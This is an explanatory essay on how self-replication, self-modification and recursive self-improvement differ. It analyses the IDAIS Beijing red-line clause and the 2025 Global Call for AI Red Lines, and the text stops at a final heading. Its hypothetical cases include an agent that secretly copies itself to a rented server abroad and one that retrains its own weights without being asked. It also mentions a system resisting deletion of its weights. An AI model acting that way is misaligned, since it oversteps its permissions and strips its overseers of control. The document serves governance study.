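# The conflation of AI self-replication with recursive self-improvement

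## Copying, changing and improving an AI system

Researchers worry that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system might replicate itself or recursively improve itself without human permission. A system replicates itself when it produces another running copy of itself. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating process in which a system makes itself or a successor more capable, and each gain makes the next one easier to reach. Computer viruses made the idea of self-replication familiar decades ago. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good on recursive self-improvement. Good reasoned in the mid-1960s that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result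 an "intelligence explosion".

Warnings about AI often mention self-replication and recursive self-improvement together, and some add a system's ability to change its own code or memory. Knowing what an AI system consists of makes it easier to see how far these three abilities overlap.

### Weights and scaffold

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a program that takes in text or other data and produces an output. Most of the model's behaviour depends on its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of researchers, defines weights in its glossary as numbers that represent the strength of connections in a neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts using examples. Once training ends, the weights are in effect a large file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy of the file gives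 the same model.

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). It can request a tool, such as a web search, but other software has to carry out the search. That software also supplies the model's instructions, stores its notes, and calls the model repeatedly in a loop until a task is finished. Developers call this software the "scaffold" or the "harness". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, prefers "harness" for the loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that usage varies. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" more simply, for everything around the model. A model and its scaffold together make an agent, a system that can take many steps towards a goal.

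In the notation of Ren and colleagues, an agent combines model parameters θ with a scaffold Σ, and an update can change either one without changing the other. Scaffold updates are usually faster and easier to undo, since they often amount to editing text. Parameter updates require another round of training, but what the model learns that way can carry across many tasks.

### What "itself" refers to

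An AI system that copies or improves "itself" could be copying or improving its weights, its running process or the whole agent. Suppose a data centre starts a second process from the same weights file. If the system is its weights, there is still one system, running twice. If it is the process, there are two. If it is the agent, the number depends on whether the second process also has the first one's instructions, tools and notes.

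Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as the AI system. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who use a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes a similar entity, a self confined to a single conversation. Such a self is literally a transcript together with a program, so anyone with access can copy it, cut it up or edit one of the copies. What a system identifies with may also affect its behaviour. According to *The Artificial Self*, a system that identified with its weights might try to prevent their deletion, whereas one that identified with a whole family of models might regard its replacement by a newer version as natural.

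The word "self" fits recursive self-improvement less well. Yampolskiy points out that a system that went through many rounds of it could end up with almost none of its original code, and asks what "self" would then refer to. He suggests describing the system instead as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the route from human-level to superhuman AI, uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process of improvement feeds back into itself. So the "self" in self-replication is a particular system, which afterwards exists in two copies, while in recursive self-improvement it may be a series of systems, none of them a copy of any other.

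### Four questions

With the whole agent, weights and scaffold together, as the "self", four questions are enough to tell the main terms apart.

An AI system self-replicates when it brings about another running instance of itself. A copy of its weights on a disk does not yet count, because nothing is running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, defines self-replication more strictly, requiring the agent to reproduce its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in on other machines, without human supervision. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires the model to maintain its copies as well as create them. Neither definition requires the copy to be better than the original.

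An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own memory, instructions, scaffold or weights, whether or not the change improves it. Yampolskiy gives the example of a computer virus that rewrites its code so that detection software will not recognise it, but keeps the same underlying algorithm. The virus copies and changes itself without getting better at solving any problem.

A change is self-improvement if the resulting system is more able. This can be hard to judge because ability has to be measured against some standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a version as better only according to some evaluator, which may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or a human judge. For a general-purpose system, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, leaving it unclear whether the system as a whole has improved.

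The word "recursive" adds the requirement that one gain speed up the next. Yampolskiy requires a system that "gets better at getting better", and the criterion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps also alters how it produces its next improvement. Many improvements don't meet this requirement. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, became far stronger, but it did so within a fixed learning framework that people had designed (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

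Even when a system does improve itself, the gains can run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and is then given its own source code as input. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is no further gain.

Suppose a research system needs ten weeks to find its first improvement, which lets it work 25% faster. If the second improvement takes the same amount of work, it arrives after eight weeks. If it takes 50% more work, it would have needed fifteen weeks at the old speed and needs twelve at the new one. The first improvement saves three weeks, but progress still slows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this balance as a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the research productivity that a gain adds with the rising difficulty of further progress. Development becomes self-amplifying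 when the added productivity outweighs the added difficulty. Predictions of a rapid take-off depend on an assumption about this balance. In Yampolskiy's summary, Chalmers argues that enough generations of AI would lead to superintelligence, but only on the premise that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation.

### One agent, four events

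An agent that does office work for a company might do four things. (a) It starts a second instance of itself, with the same weights and scaffold, to get through a backlog. (b) It merges two lists in its notes file and works exactly as well as before. (c) It rewrites the code of the tool it uses to read spreadsheets, and its score on a spreadsheet test goes up. (d) It designs a training run for a new model, which turns out to be better at AI research than the agent and designs the training run for the next model.

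| Event | Another running instance? | Anything changed? | More able? | Next gain faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Starts a second instance | Yes | No | No | No |
| (b) Tidies its notes | No | Yes | No | No |
| (c) Rewrites a tool | No | Yes | Yes, at spreadsheets | No |
| (d) Designs a successor | A new model, but no copy | Only in the new model | Yes | Yes, if research does not get harder too quickly |

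Something close to the first event happens all the time. AI companies run one model for many users at once, and agents already call on other agents for help. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes agents that delegate hours of work in this way. These helpers are not always copies, since they may run on different models with different instructions. Even a copy may not meet the stricter definition of self-replication, which requires the agent to move its own weights and software to other machines. In all these cases the weights don't change. Two instances may clear the backlog sooner than one, but neither can solve a problem that the original could not. Whether a very large number of copies would amount to a more intelligent system is a separate dispute. On the related question of hardware, Yampolskiy argues that a system that buys more memory has not improved recursively,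 although one that engineers a faster kind of memory may have.

Editing the notes file is a minimal form of self-modification. This kind of long-term memory is stored outside the model, and the scaffold feeds it back in when a task calls for it. In this example, the merged list doesn't affect the agent's work. Another edit might save the agent time or remove an entry that mattered, and the only way to find out would be to compare its work before and after the edit.

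Such a comparison exists for the spreadsheet tool, and the agent did better. But the same agent, with the same weights, wrote the new code, and a good spreadsheet reader doesn't help it write the next tool. The answer to the fourth question would be different if the agent had improved the editor it uses to write code. That possibility is why researchers are interested in agents that rewrite their own software, and it also means that nobody can answer the fourth question just by looking at which file changed.

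The last event involves neither a copy nor any change to the agent. The company could switch the agent off on the day the training run begins, and the sequence would continue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible paths to catastrophe, states that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself. The loop may include AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres. It may also repeat without speeding up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, has a scale of evidence that helps distinguish a loop that merely repeats from one that accelerates. The first level is adaptation within one task, and the second is a lasting gain in ability. At the third level, a system inherits a revised method of improvement. At the fourth, the method has verifiably become better at producing improvements. A new model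 that designs its successor no better than its predecessor designed it would reach the third level but not the fourth.

Agents already start other agents, edit their notes and rewrite their tools. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote of this fourth event, "We are not there yet". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper published the following month, likewise finds that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

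### One label for several events

Public texts often use one label for several of these events. A statement that scientists issued in Beijing in 2024 covers copying and improvement in a single clause. Journalists can be even less precise. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the interviewer asks the law professor Jonathan Zittrain whether recursive self-improvement is "basically AI working without human prompt". Zittrain answers by describing an AI that creates a better child, which then creates a child of its own. Specialists also use the terms inconsistently. Yampolskiy called the middle level of his classification, improvement without recursion, "weak self-improvement". That level appears as "Weak RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in the summary of his scheme in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, so a label for the fourth question now covers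 systems that pass only the third. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, complain that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions. Nearly all the work they found improves a system against a fixed external standard.

This might be only loose wording, but it could matter in practice if the events give different warning signs. An agent that copied itself without permission would probably leave traces in computer systems, such as processes that nobody had started or large transfers of data. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* raises the concern that copies would spread beyond the developer's infrastructure, where they would be harder to control. A developer could guard against that by protecting the weights file and limiting the agent's access to other machines. Event (d) might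 produce none of these signs, because it could take place on the developer's own computers with the developer's full consent. The developer would then need to watch the pace of research, and safeguards would have to include tests of each new model and some limit on how much of the work proceeds without human review. A further difficulty is that, in the model presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the self-amplifying phase does not begin at any particular level of intelligence, and current evaluations measure parts of the loop without showing how a gain in research ability affects later development.

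There are also reasons to group these events together. As Ren and colleagues describe John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, which he developed from the late 1940s, a machine builds another by following a symbolic description that it can copy exactly or with variations. Copying and improvement would then use much the same machinery, and von Neumann thought that above a certain level of complexity automata could produce others more capable than themselves. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* compares self-improving AI to living things on the basis of autonomy. Organisms reproduce and evolve without scientists redesigning them at each step, and a self-improving AI would likewise carry on without human intervention. An agent might also combine copying and improvement by starting a hundred instances of itself and setting them all to work on a successor.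 Someone drafting a rule before either ability has matured could reasonably want it to cover both.

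## The Beijing statement's clause on autonomous replication or improvement

The 2024 clause that covers both copying and improvement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The statement from that meeting, IDAIS (2023), was a general appeal for mandatory registration of advanced models, third-party audits, and procedures for immediately shutting down an unsafe system. At the second meeting, in Beijing, the scientists drew up a list of red lines that no AI system should cross or be able to cross.

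The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The participants agreed on a joint text after the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, lists 24 signatories, while the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25. They include the four founders, Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, although neither had previously expressed major concern about such risks. Concordia AI points out that the text contains no binding requirements, so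 their signatures committed the two companies to nothing concrete.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, the first of which is "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". Under the other four, no system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. Nor should any system be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. The signatories described the list as incomplete and promised to add to it at later meetings.

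### Four acts in two sentences

The clause has two sentences. The first rules out any AI system that would "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The second applies this to both "exact copies of itself" and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

The clause covers four acts by an AI system: copying itself exactly, building a different system of about the same ability, building a more capable one, and improving itself. A model could build a system of about the same ability by training a new model on its own answers.

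Only making an exact copy is self-replication in the usual sense. Building a more capable system could be one step of recursive self-improvement, but the word "recursive" does not appear in the clause, which covers even a single improvement, such as the office agent's better spreadsheet tool.

The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 had already paired self-replication with recursive self-improvement. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the project page of researchers who test whether models can copy themselves, quotes the Beijing clause to justify that work. It also quotes the Asilomar principle as demanding "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate". Bengio endorsed both texts, but they differ a good deal. The Asilomar principle applies only to systems that people design for these purposes, and it would allow them under strict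 control. The Beijing clause applies regardless of what the designers intended, and it covers improvement of any kind.

The clause allows a large model to train a small spam filter without human approval, because the filter is less able than the model. It also allows self-modification that brings no gain, so Yampolskiy's self-rewriting virus would break the rule only by copying itself. The phrase "similar or greater abilities" stops a system from getting round the rule by altering a few weights in each copy. That is a good reason to treat an exact copy and a near-copy alike, but it doesn't explain why the same rule should cover an agent's improvements to its own tools.

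### Capability, permission and dependence

The words "be able to" make the clause a limit on capability. A system that has never copied itself still crosses the line if it could do so without approval and assistance. The line on power seeking limits actions instead, so a system that could gain influence but never tries to does not cross it. A limit on capability lets a developer test for danger before anything has gone wrong. The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, using "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

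What a system can do also depends on where it runs. A model may have the computer administration skills to copy a weights file but no access to the file. If "able" refers to skill, this model violates the clause, and the developer could comply only by making it worse at ordinary technical work. If "able" refers to opportunity, the developer can comply by restricting access to the weights, and the model's skill matters only if those restrictions fail.

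The approval requirement makes more sense as a limit on opportunity than on skill, since giving or refusing permission doesn't change what a system knows how to do. The developer would have to prevent the system from proceeding until a person agrees, much as a bank's software might hold a large transfer until a manager signs. The signatories wrote "human" without specifying a developer or regulator, so a user who tells an agent to copy itself to a rented server has arguably given explicit approval. They also left open whether a person must approve every act or can give a standing permission.

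Assistance requires people to contribute something to the work. A system can have approval without assistance, as when a company instructs its AI to design and train the next model and then leaves it alone for six months. It can also have assistance without approval, as when a careless employee helps it copy itself and nobody in authority has agreed. Whether these events cross the line depends on how one reads "approval and assistance". Both events cross it if a system always needs approval and assistance, but neither does if the clause forbids only what happens with neither.

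The more natural reading is that a system needs both human approval and human assistance. This matters most for recursive self-improvement. If a developer consents to the whole process, every stage has approval, and the process violates the clause only because it lacks human assistance. If the clause required approval alone, a company could automate all of its research and still comply.

Dependence on human help is hard to preserve. A company can require approval indefinitely, but a system needs people's help only while there is something it cannot do, and better models can do more. The company could reserve a step for a person, such as starting the training run, but if pressing a button counts as assistance, then requiring "assistance" adds nothing to requiring "approval".

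### Three cases

The clause's requirements depend on how strictly it is read. On the strict reading, a system is "able" if it has the skill, every act of copying or improvement needs its own approval, and people must do some part of the work that the system could not. On the loose reading, a system is "able" only if it does copy or improve itself, a standing permission is enough, and supplying machines and instructions counts as assistance.

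| Case | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts more instances of a model when traffic rises | Crosses the line, if the scaling software is part of the AI system | Does not cross |
| An agent edits its own code | Crosses, if the edit makes it more able | Crosses only if nobody permitted such edits and the agent becomes more able |
| A laboratory model writes most of its successor's training code | Crosses, if the model could have done the rest | Does not cross |

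In the cloud service, a program counts the waiting requests and starts another instance when the queue gets too long. Engineers wrote the rule, set an upper limit and provided the machines, which is enough approval and assistance on the loose reading. On the strict reading, the new instance is unauthorised because nobody approved that particular copy. It is doubtful, though, that the system has copied *itself*, because the model takes no part in the decision. This objection does not apply if an agent requests the second instance on its own initiative. The strict reading would also forbid a normal way of serving customers, which the signatories from Zhipu AI and ByteDance can hardly have intended.

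The self-editing agent was a topical example when the statement came out. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) suggested that a fatalistic reader might think AI had already passed some of the lines, or soon would, and mentioned the coding tool Devin in connection with this one. Suppose an agent's owner has told it to keep its tools in good order, and it rewrites one of them and scores higher on a test. The instruction covers the edit on the loose reading but not on the strict one, since no person approved this particular change. Requiring a person to review each edit before it takes effect would supply the approval, and some assistance as well if the reviewer corrects the code. The clause covers only edits that improve the agent, but approval has to come before the test that would show an improvement, so a careful developer would have to require approval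 for all edits, including the useless ones.

In the laboratory, people choose the goal, buy the chips and start the training run, so they both approve and assist. Whether the model needs their help depends on what it could do without them, not on how much of the code it writes. A model that writes 95% of the code but fails every time it attempts the rest still needs people, while one that writes half but could have written it all violates the clause on the strict reading, even though engineers did half the work. To find out, the laboratory would have to withdraw the people and see whether the model finished the project alone. If it did, the test would have produced the kind of system that the clause is meant to prevent.

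The strict reading can cover all three cases, including the harmless one, while the loose reading covers only the agent that edits its code against its owner's wishes. A more workable interpretation requires a person to control a barrier that the system cannot get past. The cloud service complies as long as the engineers' upper limit holds, the agent complies if it cannot put its own edits into use, and the laboratory model complies if it cannot start a training run. This interpretation accounts for both "able" and "approval". It gives less guidance about the company that opens the barrier and leaves the system unattended for six months, where compliance again depends on how much assistance the clause requires.

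### Reasons for the grouping

The signatories gave no reason in the statement for putting copying and improvement in one clause, and the organisers gave none in their announcement or on the dialogues' page. The organisers' summary lists the two separately, referring to systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". It also omits approval and assistance, using only "autonomously" to cover both.

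The enforcement plan in the IDAIS statement suggests a possible reason for covering replication and improvement in one clause. The signatories wanted countries to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that governments could see the most advanced AI within their borders and limit its spread. An unauthorised copy, or a successor that a system built unnoticed, would be missing from the register, and a system that had improved itself since registration would no longer match its entry. All these acts would make the register inaccurate, so one rule against them is reasonable. However, registration would not prevent them equally well, because training a successor takes a training run that the developer would have to register, while copying a model takes no training.

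*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, one of whom signed the statement, accepts the Beijing list as a first step but describes it as "somewhat ad hoc" and without a theory to justify it. Its own approach starts from how a disaster unfolds: something triggers a failure, the AI system starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. A red line should filter out the trigger, speed up the response to the failure, or slow the spread.

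Zeng and colleagues derive four lines from this. AI must not bypass human oversight, help anyone take intentional action against masses of people without their consent, change the operating rules of infrastructure without authorisation, or independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity. When explaining these lines, they treat copying and improvement separately. They put self-replication under the infrastructure line, together with excessive use of resources, because limiting the expansion of infrastructure would restrain both, and self-enhancement under the research line.

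When Zeng and colleagues compare their list with the Beijing one, they assign the whole clause on replication or improvement to the research line, because it concerns "unforeseeable ability and uncontrollable power consumption" resulting from research that does not benefit people. This is the closest any signatory's explanation comes to a rationale for the grouping, but it joins two worries more than it identifies a common one. Unforeseeable ability is a danger of improvement, while runaway consumption is at least as much a danger of copying. An agent that copies itself to a rented server does no research, so a rule about research would not stop it. They also place the Beijing line on weapons under research, so a shared heading in their scheme is weak evidence that two risks belong together.

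### Wording in the later statements

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". It does not reword the Beijing clause, but acknowledges that scientists need to reach further agreement on what the lines should be. It also adds early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line and needs stricter checks. These would be useful because a developer could tighten its checks before a model was able to copy or improve itself entirely without people. A developer could set one threshold for copying and another for research, although the signatories did not propose this. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints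 the Venice text and explains the Beijing lines in brackets with the organisers' short list of verbs, which omits "approval" and "assistance".

By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the emphasis had moved from systems' capabilities to their behaviour. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the resulting "Shanghai Consensus" as warning that advanced systems may deceive people and escape their control, and as calling for "global verifiable behavioral red lines". The organisers likewise refer to actions that AI must never take. A rule about behaviour would not prohibit a model that could copy itself but never does, and it would make the cloud service and the self-editing agent easier to judge. But it would lose the main advantage of "be able to", which is that a developer can find the danger before the system acts on it. A few months earlier, a World Economic Forum (2025)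 piece that refers to the Beijing statement had also taken the behavioural approach, giving "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a line that AI must not cross.

People close to the dialogues had meanwhile begun to list the two risks separately. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the Shanghai text. That same month, the two organisations presented a risk framework that, according to Concordia AI, lists uncontrolled autonomous AI research and self-replication as separate items. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused mainly on misuse by people. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the meeting's declaration as a warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

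The Beijing wording has become harder to apply as the two abilities have developed at different speeds. El Cronista's *UN*, a news report on a conference held alongside the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, cites the view of Adam Gleave, who signed the Beijing statement, and Nick Moës of The Future Society that models had already shown they could replicate themselves. It presents recursive self-improvement as a further, imminent risk. If Gleave and Moës are right, and those models could copy themselves without human approval and assistance, a government that had adopted the Beijing clause word for word would have to treat them as violating it, even if they could contribute little to building a successor.

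## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines and the test of human approval

An altered version of the Beijing clause appeared eighteen months later in a campaign for an international agreement on AI. Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the campaign at the United Nations (UN) on 22 September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

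About 200 people initially signed the call. By mid-2026 the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, listed more than 300, along with over 90 organisations. All four founders of the Beijing dialogues signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Roman Yampolskiy and two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, also signed, so red lines have support from people whose own work they would restrict.

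It is less clear what has to exist by the end of 2026. According to PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025), the group wanted an internationally binding agreement. The French text of the call asks for a political agreement. For the end of the year, the organisers suggest something more modest still, either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that launches them.

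By late November 2026, a full agreement looked out of reach. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. A framework that took the full year would come almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. Guterres also told the Security Council that states needed to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A few days earlier, talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, had ended with a decision to continue discussions until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

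The disagreement is partly about whether an international body should set such limits at all. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month, at the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Governments also differ over which risks matter, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes the gap between richer and poorer countries as especially wide.

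### The example headed "Autonomous self-replication"

The call contains no red lines. The signatories mention dangers including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control, and leave it to governments to decide what to prohibit. Possible lines appear only in the FAQ on the campaign's website. According to a note there, the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line, and scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions.

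The organisers divide their examples into uses of AI by people and behaviours of AI systems. Under the behaviour headed "Autonomous self-replication", they propose to prohibit the development and deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The rule covers improvement as well as copying, but no heading in the list mentions self-improvement.

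The organisers credit the example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, meaning the Beijing statement, but they changed its wording. The Beijing heading named both replication and improvement. The added word "significantly" would exempt minor gains such as the office agent's better spreadsheet tool. This improves on the Beijing text, although someone must now decide how large a gain counts as significant. The organisers also dropped the requirement of human assistance, so a company that authorised fully automated research would comply.

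Elsewhere on the same page, the organisers say the Beijing scientists want to restrict systems that can replicate or evolve "without human oversight". Oversight is different from authorisation, since a manager can authorise a process and never check it, or closely monitor one that nobody authorised.

The organisers also conflate the two risks when they explain why governments should act in 2026. They write that AI may soon program better than any human, which would further speed up AI progress. They then cite a forecast of when AI systems could replicate and spread on the internet, taken from safety evaluations Google DeepMind published in 2024. The earliest date is late 2025 and the median is 2027. That forecast doesn't estimate when AI could speed up AI research, so it can't show how urgent that risk is.

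A narrower line was available. The example in the World Economic Forum piece covers only copying, on the grounds that self-replication undermines human control.

### The dispute over clear lines

In a discussion of the call on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, a reader argued that the most important red line would be one against superintelligence. The reader reasoned that specific bans on weapons or self-replication would do little to hold back systems that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, one of the call's two lead organisers, agreed, but replied that a red line should also catch the precursors of such systems, and that this was why the list had one on self-improvement.

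This is a good reason to have a red line on self-improvement, but not to put it under the same heading as copying. Copying itself to another server brings a model no closer to superintelligence, unless enough copies together count as a more intelligent system. Although self-improvement is not a separate item, Segerie also referred to "a red line on self-improvement" as though it were.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the examples were not red lines, which he defined as identifiable thresholds that lead to drastic action when crossed. He saw no such threshold for autonomous self-replication, because models keep getting better at the relevant tests. He made up deliberately bad red lines in the same format, including a ban on AI systems that take water from communities with a shortage, and argued that nothing in the campaign's approach distinguished its examples from his. He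 also worried that people had signed the call with very different rules in mind.

Segerie conceded that some proposed red lines are useless and some might do harm. But he argued that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum probability of catastrophe, and they could have chosen a figure ten times higher or lower. A technical body could likewise set the figures for AI and revise them as the science advanced, without changing the treaty. He pointed to a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework as a possible template. That threshold depends on how much AI speeds up the development of new models.

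Habryka is right about the example as written, since the organisers attach no number or test to "significantly". Segerie's answer shows how someone could supply one, since the speed of AI research could be a measure of self-improvement. But it wouldn't measure self-replication, for which a regulator might test whether a model can obtain a server, transfer its weights and start them running. A precise version of the example would therefore need two thresholds, which weakens the case for grouping the two capabilities.

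Participants in a follow-up meeting in London in December 2025 separated self-replication from recursive self-improvement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises the meeting, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. They grouped attempts at self-replication with deception and resistance to shutdown, as ways a system might pursue hidden objectives. They treated recursive self-improvement as a separate risk, together with the automation of companies' research.

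The proposed remedies also differed. Participants suggested limiting a system's ability to acquire resources by keeping advanced models away from the hardware that hosts them and from large cloud and financial services. These measures would also make it harder for a model to copy itself. To prevent self-improvement, participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time. This ban would not cover the most familiar way to produce a better model, in which a company trains a new one from scratch and replaces the old one. Participants also noted that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any limit contentious.

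### Permission as the common element

The best argument for keeping copying and improvement together is that both can take a decision away from people. An agent that copies itself decides how many instances will run and where, while one that improves itself decides what it will be able to do. These decisions belong to whoever is responsible for the agent, and an inspector can check whether that person gave permission without first settling difficult questions about intelligence.

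*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contrasts autonomous self-replication with power-seeking, which is hard to define. A system that answers persuasively, or obtains more computing power for a harmless task, might be seeking power or might just be doing its job well. The article defines autonomous self-replication as "copying or improving itself without human approval" and suggests that a clear technical definition should be easier for this behavior because the actions and outcomes are identifiable.

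That is plausible for copying. Improvement can be detected only by testing, but a rule requiring approval for every change to the weights avoids this difficulty, because the inspector only has to compare the changes with the approvals.

Defining a red line clearly does not ensure that developers comply with it. Under the approach in the OECD article, regulators would decide which cases are plainly acceptable and which are plainly unacceptable, narrow the grey area between them, and then require developers to prove that their systems comply. According to the article, developers of current language models probably could not prove this, since they cannot fully explain how their models reach decisions or rule out every prompt that might make a model misbehave.

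Copying and improvement, each with and without approval, give four kinds of case:

| | Approved | Unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | A bank lets its customer-service agent run up to fifty instances of itself on the bank's servers | The agent rents a server abroad and starts a copy of itself there, without telling anyone |
| **Improving** | A company instructs its models to design and train a more capable successor | An agent uses idle computers to retrain its own weights overnight, although nobody asked it to |

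A rule based on approval permits everything in the left-hand column and forbids everything in the right-hand one. For copying, this separates the safe case from the dangerous one fairly well. The bank knows how many instances it has and can stop them all, whereas the copy abroad would keep running after the bank switched off the original. But as with the Beijing clause, unless lawmakers specify whose approval counts, anyone could give it, even a criminal who deliberately releases a self-copying agent.

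When applied to improvement, the rule rightly forbids the overnight retraining, since nobody would have checked the result before the agent went back to work. But it lets the company have its models build a successor, even if that successor builds another. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could fall entirely within that cell of the table, since his argument works just as well if the machines follow their owners' instructions.

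Much of the recent concern is about this approved work. The risk that The Future Society describes includes companies deliberately using AI to "automate and supercharge" their own research. In September 2026 CeSIA and The Future Society, which manage the campaign, joined a third organisation in a new appeal, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement names recursive self-improvement and urges governments to limit it. Four days later Mark Brakel (2026), the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of advanced models in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wants immediate limits on companies' *use* of recursive self-improvement, and companies have presumably approved the techniques they use.

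Human approval is a weaker check on recursive self-improvement than on self-replication because the person approving it knows less about the result. Someone who approves a copy already knows the model, and mainly needs to ask where the copy will run and who can stop it. Someone who approves the training of a successor doesn't yet know what it will be able to do. The company also has a commercial interest in approving the training. If competitors are doing the same work, its managers may see refusal as a decision to fall behind.

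The word "capable" could support the example, but, as with "able" in the Beijing clause, only if it refers to the model's skill. In that case, a model able to do all the research alone might be illegal even if its owner approved everything it did. If "capable" refers to opportunity, a company that unlocks its training computers only for approved projects stays within the rule.

### Conditional approval and the warning value of disobedience

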